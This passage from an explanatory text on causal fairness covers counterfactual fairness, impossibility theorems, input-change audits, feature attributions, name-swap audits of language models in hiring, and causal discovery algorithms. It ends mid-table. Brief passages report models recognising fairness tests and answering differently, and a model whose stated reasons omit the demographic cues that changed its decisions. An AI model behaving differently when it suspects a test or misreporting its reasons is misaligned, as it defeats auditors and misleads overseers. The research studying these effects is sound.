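| Selection on the features | Finances and group both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Sufficiency, which they call calibration |

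Each match follows from the graph. In the prosecution example, the path between W and race is W → crime → recorded crime ← race. Recorded crime is a collider, so a predictor based on W is independent of race. In the laboratory example, the file contains only people who had tests, which opens a path from W to A through the disease Y. Conditioning on Y blocks that path, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds. In the bank example, the path from Y to A runs through W, so Y is independent of A once W is known.

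For the bank, this gives sufficiency only if the output keeps all the information that W has about Y. For example, suppose that customers with high, medium and low savings have a 90%, 70% and 30% chance of repaying, whatever their group, and that the bank approves those with high or medium savings. If half the approved customers from group 0 have high savings but only a quarter of those from group 1 do, then 80% of the approved customers from group 0 will repay, compared with 75% of those from group 1. Sufficiency fails even though the approvals depend only on savings, which group does not affect. A program that reported each customer's chance of repaying would satisfy sufficiency.

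Anthis and Veitch tested the matches on a census income dataset, to which they added a simulated protected attribute. They biased the data in each of the three ways and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version. The gap between the groups on the matching criterion was at most 0.004, while the gaps on the other two criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82.

They also suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing methods for enforcing group criteria. This looks risky because inferring counterfactual fairness from a group criterion requires faithfulness. A program trained to equalise acceptance rates may do so by cancellation, as Rule 3 does, and that would violate the theorem's faithfulness assumption.

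### Beigang's impossibility theorem

Chouldechova showed that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict when groups have different base rates (shares with Y = 1). In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang proves that counterfactual fairness conflicts with both under certain conditions. The theorem also appeared that year in an article, *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness*.

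Suppose an employer accepts everyone who passes an aptitude test. Group membership has no effect on the test result, and half of each group passes. But members of group 1 tend to do worse in the job because some of their colleagues refuse to work with them.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Would do well, among all applicants | 70% | 50% |
| Would do well, among the accepted | 90% | 70% |
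| Would do well, among the rejected | 50% | 30% |
| Accepted, among those who would do well | 64% | 70% |
| Accepted, among those who would not | 17% | 30% |

The rule is counterfactually fair because it uses only a non-descendant of A. It violates predictive parity because accepted applicants from group 1 perform worse. It also violates equalized odds because, among people who would perform equally well, those from group 1 are more likely to be accepted.

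The following assumptions are enough to derive the conflict in general:

- A has no common causes with the background factors, and selection has not distorted the records;
- the base rates differ between the groups;
- Y has only two values, which matters only for equalized odds;
- Ŷ is informative, meaning that it is not independent of Y, which again matters only for equalized odds.

By the first assumption, a counterfactually fair predictor is independent of A. Now suppose that it also satisfies predictive parity in the wide sense, which covers rejected people as well as accepted ones. The base rate in group a is

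P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) × P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. Predictive parity makes the first factor the same in both groups, and the independence of Ŷ and A does the same for the second. The base rates would therefore be equal, which contradicts the second assumption.

The wide sense of predictive parity is necessary because a counterfactually fair predictor can satisfy parity among accepted people alone, even when base rates are unequal. Suppose that everyone who passes the aptitude test would do well, whichever group they belong to, and that half of those who fail in group 0 would do well but none of those who fail in group 1 would. Then all the accepted applicants do well, and the difference in base rates comes entirely from the rejected ones. Kusner and colleagues, who discuss the older conflict between error rates and predictive parity,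 include the equation for rejected people in their definition of parity.

For equalized odds, let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates. Let r₁ be the acceptance rate among people who would do well and r₀ the rate among people who would not. Equalized odds makes r₁ and r₀ the same in both groups, so the acceptance rate in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)pₐ.

Since Ŷ is independent of A, the probability of a positive output must be equal for both groups, so (r₁ − r₀)(p₀ − p₁) = 0. The base rates differ, so r₁ = r₀, and the output carries no information about Y. An informative predictor that is independent of A therefore can't satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ.

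This last argument fails when there are three outcomes. Suppose a bank approves all the borrowers who would repay on time, half of those who would repay late, and none who would default. These three kinds of borrower make up 25%, 50% and 25% of group 0, and 40%, 20% and 40% of group 1. The bank approves half of each group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, even though the approvals are informative and the groups repay differently.

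The first step of the derivation uses the Markov condition to infer that A is independent of the predictor's inputs, since no path connects them. The derivation doesn't need minimality, because we assumed unequal base rates directly. We would need it if we knew only that the graph has an arrow A → Y. If A is Y's only parent, minimality guarantees that the base rates differ, since otherwise we could delete the arrow. If Y has other parents, the base rates can still be equal, just as the acceptance rates were under the crossed rule.

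*The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (2020) derives similar conflicts from the graphs alone. For example, equalized odds holds in the graph A → Y → Ŷ because observing Y blocks the path. The paper concludes that demographic parity must fail, since the path is open when Y is not observed. For a binary Y, minimality is enough to justify this conclusion, because it makes A and Y dependent and Y and Ŷ dependent, so neither factor in (r₁ − r₀)(p₀ − p₁) is zero. For the bank with three outcomes, the same graph is minimal but demographic parity holds, so in general the argument needs faithfulness.

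### Which assumption to give up

If A and the predictor's inputs have a common cause, all three criteria can hold together. Suppose that group and qualification share a cause but neither affects the other, and that all the qualified applicants and no others would do the job well. Rule 1 is then counterfactually fair. It also makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%.

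This may not avoid the problem as easily as it seems to. Kusner and colleagues say that if using a cause of the protected attribute seems wrong, the problem is with the list of protected attributes. For example, if race is on the list and a mother's race affects her child's, then her race should normally be on it too. Adding the common cause to A would make qualification a descendant of A, so Rule 1 would no longer be counterfactually fair. Silva stresses that the definition never required such additions. Deciding which attributes to protect is a value judgement that someone has to make before applying the definition.

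Society could also try to equalise the base rates. In the aptitude example, the employer could deal with the colleagues who refuse to work with members of group 1. Otto Sahlgren's *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* identifies three disagreements behind the debate over the older impossibility results, which have led people to different views about whether fair prediction is feasible. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) describes Sahlgren as cautiously optimistic. But an employer choosing a rule for this year's applicants has to take the current base rates as given.

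Kusner and colleagues would keep counterfactual fairness and drop the other two criteria. In their view, if A affects Y, then Y is a poor target for prediction. Their example is a city that uses arrest records to predict crime. Because of segregated housing and uneven policing, the records partly reflect where the police patrol, so equal accuracy in predicting arrests would preserve that bias. Kusner and colleagues would rather predict the part of Y that does not depend on A. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* similarly warns that equalized odds tends to miss unfairness when protected attributes affect people's qualifications.

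Others would rather drop counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that policies designed to satisfy causal definitions of fairness are almost always worse than some available alternative on every goal the paper considers, such as the academic preparation and diversity of a university's intake. Beigang's thesis keeps modified versions of equalized odds and predictive parity, which are compatible with each other and use a statistical method called matching to compare similar members of the two groups.

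The choice depends partly on why the base rates differ. If Y is an arrest and the police watch one group more closely, it makes sense to distrust Y and any criterion that treats Y as the truth. There is much less reason to distrust Y if it is a road accident and the protected attribute is poor eyesight.

### An arrow is not yet a wrong

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that a predictor can be fair without being counterfactually fair. In Beigang's example, a transport department decides who gets a driving licence by predicting people's accident rates from their driving ability. Severe visual impairment is a protected attribute, because it is a disability, and it reduces driving ability. The graph is A → X → Ŷ, as for Rule 1. The same person would have received a different prediction without the impairment, so the predictor violates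 counterfactual fairness, but refusing the licence does not seem unfair.

Beigang explains this with the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination. For Eidelson, a person is discriminated against if they are treated worse than someone else, actual or hypothetical, because of a perceived difference between them. The refused licence fits this definition. Discrimination is wrongful only if it fails to respect the person, either by denying their equal moral worth or by failing to treat them as an individual. Beigang gives the example of a landlord who decides from an applicant's religion that they won't pay the rent, and ignores their secure job and good references. The landlord gives too much weight to the applicant's group and too little to what the applicant has done.

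A causal graph can tell us whether the protected attribute helps to explain the treatment, but not whether the treatment is disrespectful. Beigang tries to add part of the missing information by comparing the attribute's effect on the prediction with its effect on the outcome. For a person with A = a and recorded features x, the effect on the outcome is

α_Y = P(Y_{A←a} = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Y_{A←a′} = 1 | X = x, A = a),

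and α_Ŷ is the same difference for the prediction. A predictor satisfies causal relevance fairness if

α_Ŷ ≤ α_Y

for any protected attribute and any features x. Suppose an impairment raises someone's risk of an accident from 5% to 30%, so that α_Y is 0.25. A model that puts the risk at 25% with the impairment and 5% without it passes, since α_Ŷ is 0.20. A model that puts it at 60% with the impairment fails.

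The inequality depends on how we code the variables. It works in the driving example because Y = 1 is bad for the person and a is the value that makes it more likely. If we coded safe driving as 1 instead, both effects would be negative, and a model that greatly exaggerated the danger would satisfy the inequality. The inequality also allows a predictor to understate the effect or even reverse it, which Beigang defends for cases such as affirmative action. A predictor could therefore favour the protected group even when A has no effect on Y, so causal relevance fairness doesn't quite reduce to counterfactual fairness in that case, although Beigang says it does.

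A yes-or-no output can also fail the test even if the department estimates every risk perfectly. If the department flags everyone whose risk exceeds 20%, the impairment changes this person's output from 0 to 1. Its effect is then 1 on the output but 0.25 on the outcome. It seems better to apply the definition to the estimated risk and judge the threshold separately.

A more serious objection is that the attribute's effect on the outcome may itself be unjust. In the aptitude example, colleagues' hostility lowers a group 1 member's chance of doing well by 20 percentage points. An employer could mark down every applicant from group 1 by that amount and still satisfy causal relevance fairness. Silva describes a similar case, in which a business owner is more likely to default on a loan because the local community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A lender that counted this risk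 against the owner would be penalizing the owner for other people's prejudice.

Beigang expects the two definitions to agree in most striking cases of discrimination because he thinks the protected attribute usually has no effect on the outcome. His example is ethnicity and crime, where differences between groups disappear after researchers control for certain socioeconomic factors. But this would also happen if ethnicity affected those factors and they affected crime. The evidence therefore counts only against a direct influence, and α_Y also includes indirect influence. If discrimination has made one group poorer, causal relevance fairness may allow a court's risk score to reflect the effects of that discrimination.

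One reply separates predictions from decisions, as Beigang's thesis does by distinguishing predictive from allocative fairness. A prediction that ignored the hostile colleagues would be wrong about how the new employee would fare, and might hide a problem that the employer ought to solve. Silva, who defends counterfactual fairness, also asks whether a lender helps an applicant by ignoring a real risk of default. He suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure, so that a lender need not refuse people whose risk comes from prejudice. On this view, an accurate prediction is fair, but it is unjust to make the applicant bear its consequences.

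This reply preserves causal relevance fairness as a standard for forecasts but makes it a much weaker standard for decisions. An employer who passes the test has shown only that the forecast does not exaggerate the effect of group membership. The rejected applicant can still object that the employer should have dealt with the colleagues instead.

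## Evidence from experiments: changing the input and watching the output

An auditor who can run a program can take one application, change only the group field and run the program again, instead of searching its records for two applicants who differ only in group. If the output changes, the graph needs an arrow from that field to Ŷ.

A single change in the output, when only the protected attribute is changed, is enough to show influence. Like Woodward, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, require a difference at only one setting of the other variables. The auditor has found such a setting, so the conclusion doesn't depend on minimality or faithfulness. Hidden common causes can't mislead the auditor either, because the auditor decides what each field contains.

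The test also works when records cannot show whether a program uses sex. In the country that drafts all men and no women, four different programs would produce the same records, and only three of them use sex. An auditor can tell them apart by submitting two invented applications, one from a man who did not serve and one from a woman who did. A program that accepts only the man uses sex alone, and one that accepts only the woman uses service alone. If the program rejects both, it requires applicants to be male and to have served. If it accepts both, being male or having served is enough.

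A program that uses random numbers, such as a lottery, may accept an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. If the auditor makes both runs use the same draw, a changed output proves that the code uses group. An auditor who can't control the draw has to run each version many times and compare the acceptance rates. That comparison would miss a program that uses group without altering anyone's chances.

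### Proving that there is no arrow

To prove by running the program that a field has no arrow to Ŷ, an auditor has to try every combination of the other inputs. Chockler and Halpern consider a bank whose program has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. They call a program fair if, with any inputs that the regulator allows held fixed, changing the sensitive inputs never changes the decision. They prove that deciding whether a program is fair is co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a pair of applications that shows the program is unfair, but no known method can always establish quickly that no such pair exists.

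Their proof turns any logical formula into a loan program with one sensitive input. The program approves every applicant whose sensitive input is 0, but approves those with a 1 only if their other entries make the formula true. The sensitive input therefore has no effect if and only if the formula is true for every combination of entries. A fast general test for fairness would also quickly determine whether a formula is always true, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

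Chockler and Halpern don't think this will cause much trouble in practice, because a regulator needs to check only the combinations that real applicants have. For each applicant, the regulator reruns the program with the other values of the sensitive inputs, which takes few runs if there are few such values. The regulator can also test a random sample of applications. If none of 3,000 gives a different result when the group entry changes, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of all applications would.

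This is a fact about the people who apply, not about the code. A program that used group only for one very rare combination of inputs would probably pass the test, and the few applicants with that combination would have reason to object. Reading the code can sometimes show whether group affects the output without running the program. For example, if the output depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs and group has a weight of zero, changing group never changes the output.

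### The field and the trait

A program with no group field passes the test automatically, because there is no group input to change. The applicant's group may still influence the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, therefore distinguish a person's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two normally match, so the graph could use one node for both until now.

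Let A still stand for the applicant's trait, and let A* stand for the entry in the program's group field. The graph has an arrow A → A*, because the entry normally records the trait. When an auditor types in a different entry, this arrow disappears, but the applicant's trait and everything it has affected stay as they were. For a deterministic program f, the acceptance rate after setting everyone's entry to a is

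P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A* = a)) = Σ P(X = x) f(a, x),

where the sum runs over the settings x of the other inputs for which the program may accept or reject, and f is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

Suppose Rule 1's application form has a group field that the program ignores. Whichever group an auditor enters for everyone, the acceptance rate is 45%, the share of all applicants who are qualified. If group affects qualification, changing the trait itself would produce the observed rates of 60% and 30%. Janzing and colleagues point out that the calculation for the field requires knowing only that inputs cause outputs. The auditor doesn't need to know how group and qualification are related in the world, but for the same reason the result can't show how much the trait influences the output.

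Removing a field can even move its influence to another input. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the example of loan clerks who set interest rates by the formula

y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where x₁ is the borrower's salary relative to others, and z encodes race, with a positive value for white borrowers. A bank trains a program on these decisions but leaves out z. If x₂ encodes the wealth of the borrower's zip code and has a correlation of r with z, the program learns

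ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r x₂.

This assumes that salary is uncorrelated with both race and zip code, and that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose z and x₂ are each either 1 or −1, and r is 0.6. Under the clerks, white borrowers paid 2 percentage points less on average. Under the program, which doesn't receive anyone's race, the gap is 0.72 points. The program also charges people from poorer zip codes 1.2 points more than others of the same race and salary, which the clerks did not do. An auditor would find this zip code effect by changing the zip code, but not by looking for a race field.

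A dishonest bank could hide the trait in a field with an innocent name. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a bank is allowed to use salaries and convert them into its own currency units. When it converts them, it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The program can then base its decisions entirely on gender even though it has no gender field. Chockler and Halpern conclude that a regulator has to know how the bank computes every input from the original data.

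### Reading feature attributions

The same distinction affects how we should read feature attributions, which divide the credit or blame for an output among the inputs. A common method uses the Shapley value, from game theory. We start with the program's average output and reveal a person's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

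Janzing and colleagues address a dispute about how to fill in the inputs not yet revealed. The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package, averages over people who share the revealed values. Janzing and colleagues argue that we should average over everybody, because that gives the output we would expect if someone set the revealed inputs from outside and left the others alone.

In the country with the draft, suppose half the applicants are men and the program accepts anyone who served. The output for a man who served is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between sex and service. The table shows how revealing his sex changes the expected output.

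| Average over | Sex revealed first | Sex revealed second | Attribution to sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share the revealed values | from 0.5 to 1 | stays at 1 | 0.25 |
| Everybody | stays at 0.5 | stays at 1 | 0 |

The first method gives sex half the credit, although the program never reads it. This method uses only combinations that occur in the file, so it would give the same answer for all four programs that fit the file. The second method gives sex 0 for this program and either 0.25 or 0.5 for the other three, which do use it. Janzing and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which two inputs are always equal and the function depends on only one of them.

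An attribution of 0 to sex means that the sex field contributed nothing to this man's result, but his sex may still have influenced it, since he would not have served if he had been a woman. The second method also has to run the program on women who served, although there are none. A learning algorithm has no examples of such women to train on, so its output for them may be almost arbitrary.

### Changing names on résumés

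A résumé usually has no field for race or sex, but a language model may infer both from the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that de-identified résumés still reveal demographic identity through their prose. To test for bias, auditors usually change the applicant's name, a method borrowed from labour economics. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of black Americans.

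In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested eight models on 111 résumés for IT jobs. They signalled race and gender through names and pronouns, and tried four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, which consistently favoured black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from one company's description left the gaps about the same size.

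The models' written reasoning did not reveal that the demographic signal had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Asking a model why it rejected someone therefore can't replace changing the input and checking whether the decision changes.

Later audits differ in the size and direction of the gaps they found. Gao and colleagues asked fourteen models whether to advance candidates for real job postings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate salaries, suggest jobs and write recommendations.

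| Audit | Models | Size | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | 111 résumés, each with four anti-bias instructions | Name and pronoun, or college | Gaps of up to 12 points favouring black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 black–white pairs per model | Name | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured black names by up to 3.01 |
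| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 40,726 requests | Name | None of 36 planned comparisons showed a gap after correction for multiple testing |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 1,490,400 planned requests | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed since 2023, but only one of their models dates from that year. The prompt also seems to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts that didn't describe the employer, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost nothing in that kind of setting. Vohra and Ravikiran's result therefore doesn't rule out gaps in more realistic prompts.

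The same model can favour different groups on different tasks. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini's rate of advancing candidates was 1.85 percentage points higher for women than for men. In Keita and colleagues' audit, when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions of the résumés. The two audits also changed different things. Keita and colleagues' male résumés used words like "technical lead" where the female ones used words like "people manager", so those descriptions may explain part of the salary gap.

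Keita and colleagues tested this on 300 résumés by combining each name, title and set of pronouns with each style of description. The masculine descriptions raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The masculine names, titles and pronouns did so in only four. Where they had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A test that changes several features at once can show that together they affect a model's output, but not which of them are responsible.

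### What a changed name can show

If changing the race field in a deterministic program's input changes its output, the program must use that field. When an auditor changes a name and a language model's answer changes, the model may be responding to race or to something else the name suggests, or the difference may be random, since some models give different answers to identical requests. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee deterministic answers.

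In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4-mini's callback rates for white and black names differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average, but changing the name changed the decision in 7.4% of pairs. Only the white name received a callback in 871 pairs, and only the black name did in 904. The model might favour white names for some jobs and black names for others. It might also be reacting to individual names regardless of race, or varying at random. To find out, an auditor could swap two names typical of the same group and also send the same résumé twice. If the decision changed just as often in these tests, the 7.4% would be weak evidence that race affects it.

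The average effect can be near zero even when the protected attribute has a large influence. Under the crossed rule, which accepts the qualified from group 0 and the unqualified from group 1, moving everyone from group 0 to group 1 leaves the acceptance rate at 50% but reverses every decision. An audit should therefore report how many decisions changed in each direction, as Gao and colleagues do, and compare the gaps for different kinds of applicants and jobs.

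Random variation can also look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same profile under six names, each suggesting a different combination of race and gender. In an early draft, they inferred a substantial disparity because the range of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. They later realised that the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, even if names have no effect. With a corrected test, they found a small effect in some hiring conditions, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores.

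Even if a gap in scores between two sets of names is too consistent to be random, the model may be responding to perceived poverty rather than race. Morla and colleagues found that models inferred the intended race from the names almost perfectly, but the socioeconomic status they inferred also varied with race. Morla and colleagues describe a name as a proxy for perceived demographics, and whether changing it manipulates race at all depends partly on what race is.

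Karvonen and Marks have some evidence that models respond to race in particular. They replaced the candidates' names with membership of an alumni network from either a historically black college or a mostly white one of broadly similar standing. Several models favoured the candidates from the black colleges. They then used a separate set of examples to find the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished black from white people. Shifting the activations to the midpoint along this direction greatly reduced the gap between the colleges. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, and that prestige alone didn't explain the gap. But the examples may also have associated race with class, so the shift could have removed some information about both.

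Changing one part of a résumé can also create an applicant who is unlikely to exist. For example, an auditor might change the name to Emily on a résumé that lists Morehouse College, a historically black men's college. If the model's answer changed, that would show that the model responds to the name, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to avoid this problem by using US population statistics to generate 60,800 résumés with realistic combinations of education, experience, names and addresses. They then divide the influence of race or gender on a model's score into a part that passes through qualifications and a part that passes through names and addresses. The two parts can offset each other, as they do under Rule 3, so a small overall gap may hide a large influence through names. But the division depends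 on a causal model and on assumptions about the population, such as that a person's surname depends only on their race, whereas a simple name change relies on the experiment alone.

Models may also respond differently when a request is recognisable as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, and asked them to rank the candidates. The models always declared a tie, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. When the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications to disguise the comparison, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time and no longer declared ties. The rankings still showed no detectable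 racial gap, but candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places.

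## Evidence from recorded decisions: testing for an arrow

Outside investigators often can't run the program and have only a file of past decisions. If the file contains every input, they can compare people from different groups who are alike in everything else. But they seldom know which recorded variables the program uses, and with twenty variables few people are exactly alike. Causal discovery algorithms can instead infer the graph, or the part of it around the decision, from the independences in the records.

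### Deleting lines, then adding arrowheads

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different DAGs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*), so no algorithm can try them all. The best-known shortcut is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and uses independence tests to remove lines.

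Suppose an employer accepts half the qualified applicants by lottery, whatever their group, and none of the unqualified. If 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are qualified, the acceptance rates are 30% and 15%. PC first tests each pair of A, X and Ŷ on its own, and all three pairs are dependent. It then tests each pair given the third variable. Qualified applicants from both groups have a 50% chance of acceptance and unqualified applicants have none, so A and Ŷ are independent given X. PC deletes the line between A and Ŷ, stores X as the variable that separated them, and keeps the other two lines.

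Next, PC tries to direct each remaining line. It looks for two unconnected variables that both have a line to a third. If the third variable was not needed to separate them, it must be a collider, and both arrows point to it. Here X did separate A and Ŷ, so X is not a collider. PC also directs any line that would create a new collider if it pointed the other way, but this example has no such line. The result is A – X – Ŷ, without arrowheads.

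This result is consistent with A → X → Ŷ and with the two other graphs that imply the same independences. The three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and more records would not help to choose among them.

Sometimes the tests do determine the directions of the arrows. For example, the second employer may use Rule 2, which accepts anyone who is qualified or in group 0. Its two groups are equally qualified, so A and X are independent, and PC deletes the line between them without conditioning on anything. Because PC separated them without conditioning on Ŷ, it marks Ŷ as a collider and draws A → Ŷ ← X.

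PC keeps a line between two variables if they remain dependent whatever we condition on. The Markov condition justifies this step, provided that the file omits no common causes, because two variables with no arrow between them would be independent once we conditioned on the parents of the later one. Deleting a line requires faithfulness, because an independence could also come from influences that cancel. Identifying colliders also requires faithfulness. If the middle variable were not a collider, the path through it would be open unless we conditioned on it, and by faithfulness the two ends would be dependent.

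Under Rule 3, where group's two influences on the output cancel, PC immediately deletes the line between A and Ŷ and returns the false graph A → X ← Ŷ. Under Rule 1, the output is an exact copy of the qualification, so group is independent of output given qualification and independent of qualification given output. PC therefore deletes both lines and leaves group connected to nothing, even though acceptance rates differ between groups.

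*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) applied PC to Adult, a dataset of census records, and found that sex was connected with income mainly through marital status. The estimated influence was 0.175 along those paths and 0.025 along the direct arrow.

### Using what the investigator already knows

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, identify two obstacles to using causal graphs in practice: nobody had sorted the possible graphs by what they imply for fairness, and learning a graph from data often produces errors. They propose to reduce the errors by using an order of the variables that is known in almost every fairness audit. Protected attributes come first, because the other recorded variables normally can't change them. The decision comes last, and everything else lies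 in between. In the lottery example, this order turns A – X – Ŷ into A → X → Ŷ.

They report that such knowledge makes the learned graphs more accurate, which also improves the fairness assessments. An earlier workshop paper, *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, gives figures from tests on eight artificial systems with known graphs of 5 to 37 variables. The researchers drew 30 samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records from each system and tried to recover the graph with the algorithms PC, hill-climbing and LiNGAM. Hill-climbing adds or deletes one arrow at a time as long as a score improves. LiNGAM assumes linear influences and looks for the direction in which a variable's noise is independent of its causes.

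| Algorithm | Correct arrows, without and with the known order | Wrong arrows, without and with the known order |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 54%, 55% | 33%, 22% |
| Hill-climbing | 58%, 73% | 38%, 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52%, 69% | 98%, 68% |

The percentages are relative to the number of arrows in the true graph. For PC, the two conditions are not strictly comparable, because knowing the order also changes which lines PC should leave undirected. Larger samples did not get rid of the wrong arrows, which averaged 33% at 500 records and 41% at 10,000 when the order was known.

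PC gains least because it uses the order only after it has deleted lines and identified colliders. Under Rule 3, knowing that the decision comes last would rule out the arrow Ŷ → X but would not restore the line between A and Ŷ. Cohausz and colleagues also checked whether the algorithms correctly identified how each protected attribute was connected with the target. Given the order, hill-climbing did so for more than 75% of the attributes with an ordinary problematic influence, but for only about 35% of those with direct and indirect influences in opposite directions, as in Rule 3.

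Investigators can measure some of this uncertainty by repeating the search on resampled data. Valério and colleagues did so 100 times on a simulated dataset with a protected attribute and two features, and collected every graph in each resulting class. They obtained 327 graphs without background knowledge and 109 when they placed the protected attribute first. Placing it first also lowered their measure of disagreement from 0.77 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means that all the graphs agree and 1 means that every arrow appears in half of them. However, forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of the features raised the measure to 0.83. Resampling can show that a conclusion is unstable, but it can't detect an error that every sample shares, such as a missing variable.

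Zuo, Wei and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that a designer can achieve counterfactual fairness knowing only that the causal graph belongs to a class of graphs that imply the same dependences, provided the protected attribute A has no causes in the graph. The Markov condition then makes A independent of its non-descendants, and faithfulness makes every descendant depend on A, so the variables that depend on A are exactly its descendants. A therefore has the same descendants in every graph in the class, and the designer can build the predictor from the other variables. But this doesn't settle whether A influences a decision directly, because a descendant of A need not be its child.

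### Testing without the whole graph

An investigator who only wants to know about the decision may not need a graph of the other variables. Capuchin, a system by Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), requires no graph. The user lists the admissible variables, through which the protected attribute may legitimately influence the outcome. In the Berkeley admissions case, the applicant's choice of department might be admissible. The training data pass if the outcome is independent of all the inadmissible variables, including the protected attribute, given the admissible ones. Salimi and colleagues prove that any reasonable algorithm trained on such data will be fair in their sense. If the data fail, Capuchin adds or removes records until they pass. On the Adult data, its most flexible version removed almost half the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

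Capuchin's test checks for more than an arrow from A. In one of the paper's examples, an admissions office does not see applicants' gender but considers their hobbies, which gender influences. If hobbies are inadmissible, the data fail the test because admission depends on hobbies within each department. The result therefore depends on a moral judgement about hobbies that the user has to make beforehand.

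LD3, short for "local discovery for direct discrimination", tests for the arrow itself. Maasch, Gan and colleagues, in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, designed it to find the parents of one outcome, such as a decision Ŷ, and to determine whether A is among them. For each other recorded variable Z, it proceeds as follows:

1. Drop Z if it is independent of both A and Ŷ.
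2. Drop Z if it depends on Ŷ but becomes independent of Ŷ given A, since its connection with the decision then runs through A.
3. Set Z aside if it is independent of A but depends on A given Ŷ. This is the pattern of a collider, so Z is probably a cause of the decision that has no connection with A.
4. Test each remaining variable against Ŷ, given A, the variables set aside and the other remaining ones. Any that still depends on Ŷ is a parent.
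5. Test each variable set aside against Ŷ, given A, the parents already found and the others set aside. Again, any that still depends on Ŷ is a parent.
6. Test A against Ŷ, given the parents found in step 4. If they are dependent, the graph has an arrow from A to Ŷ.

The first three steps take at most four tests per variable, and each variable that remains takes one more. With n variables besides A and Ŷ, LD3 therefore runs at most 5n + 1 tests, but the number PC needs can grow exponentially with n.

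Besides the Markov condition and faithfulness, LD3 assumes that the decision affects none of the recorded variables and that the file includes all of the decision's parents. Other variables may be missing, even common causes. In the hiring example, the file could omit a region that affects both group and qualification, but it must include an address that the program reads.

If these assumptions hold, a single test of A against Ŷ given all the other variables would also answer the question. Maasch and colleagues advise against it because irrelevant variables make estimates less precise. In a simulated linear system, conditioning on all the other variables made the variance of the estimated direct effect 7.8 to 9.6 times higher than conditioning on the parents alone.

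With unlimited records, PC and LD3 would give these answers about the hiring rules:

| Rule | Does the rule use group? | Does PC find the arrow? | Does LD3 find the arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
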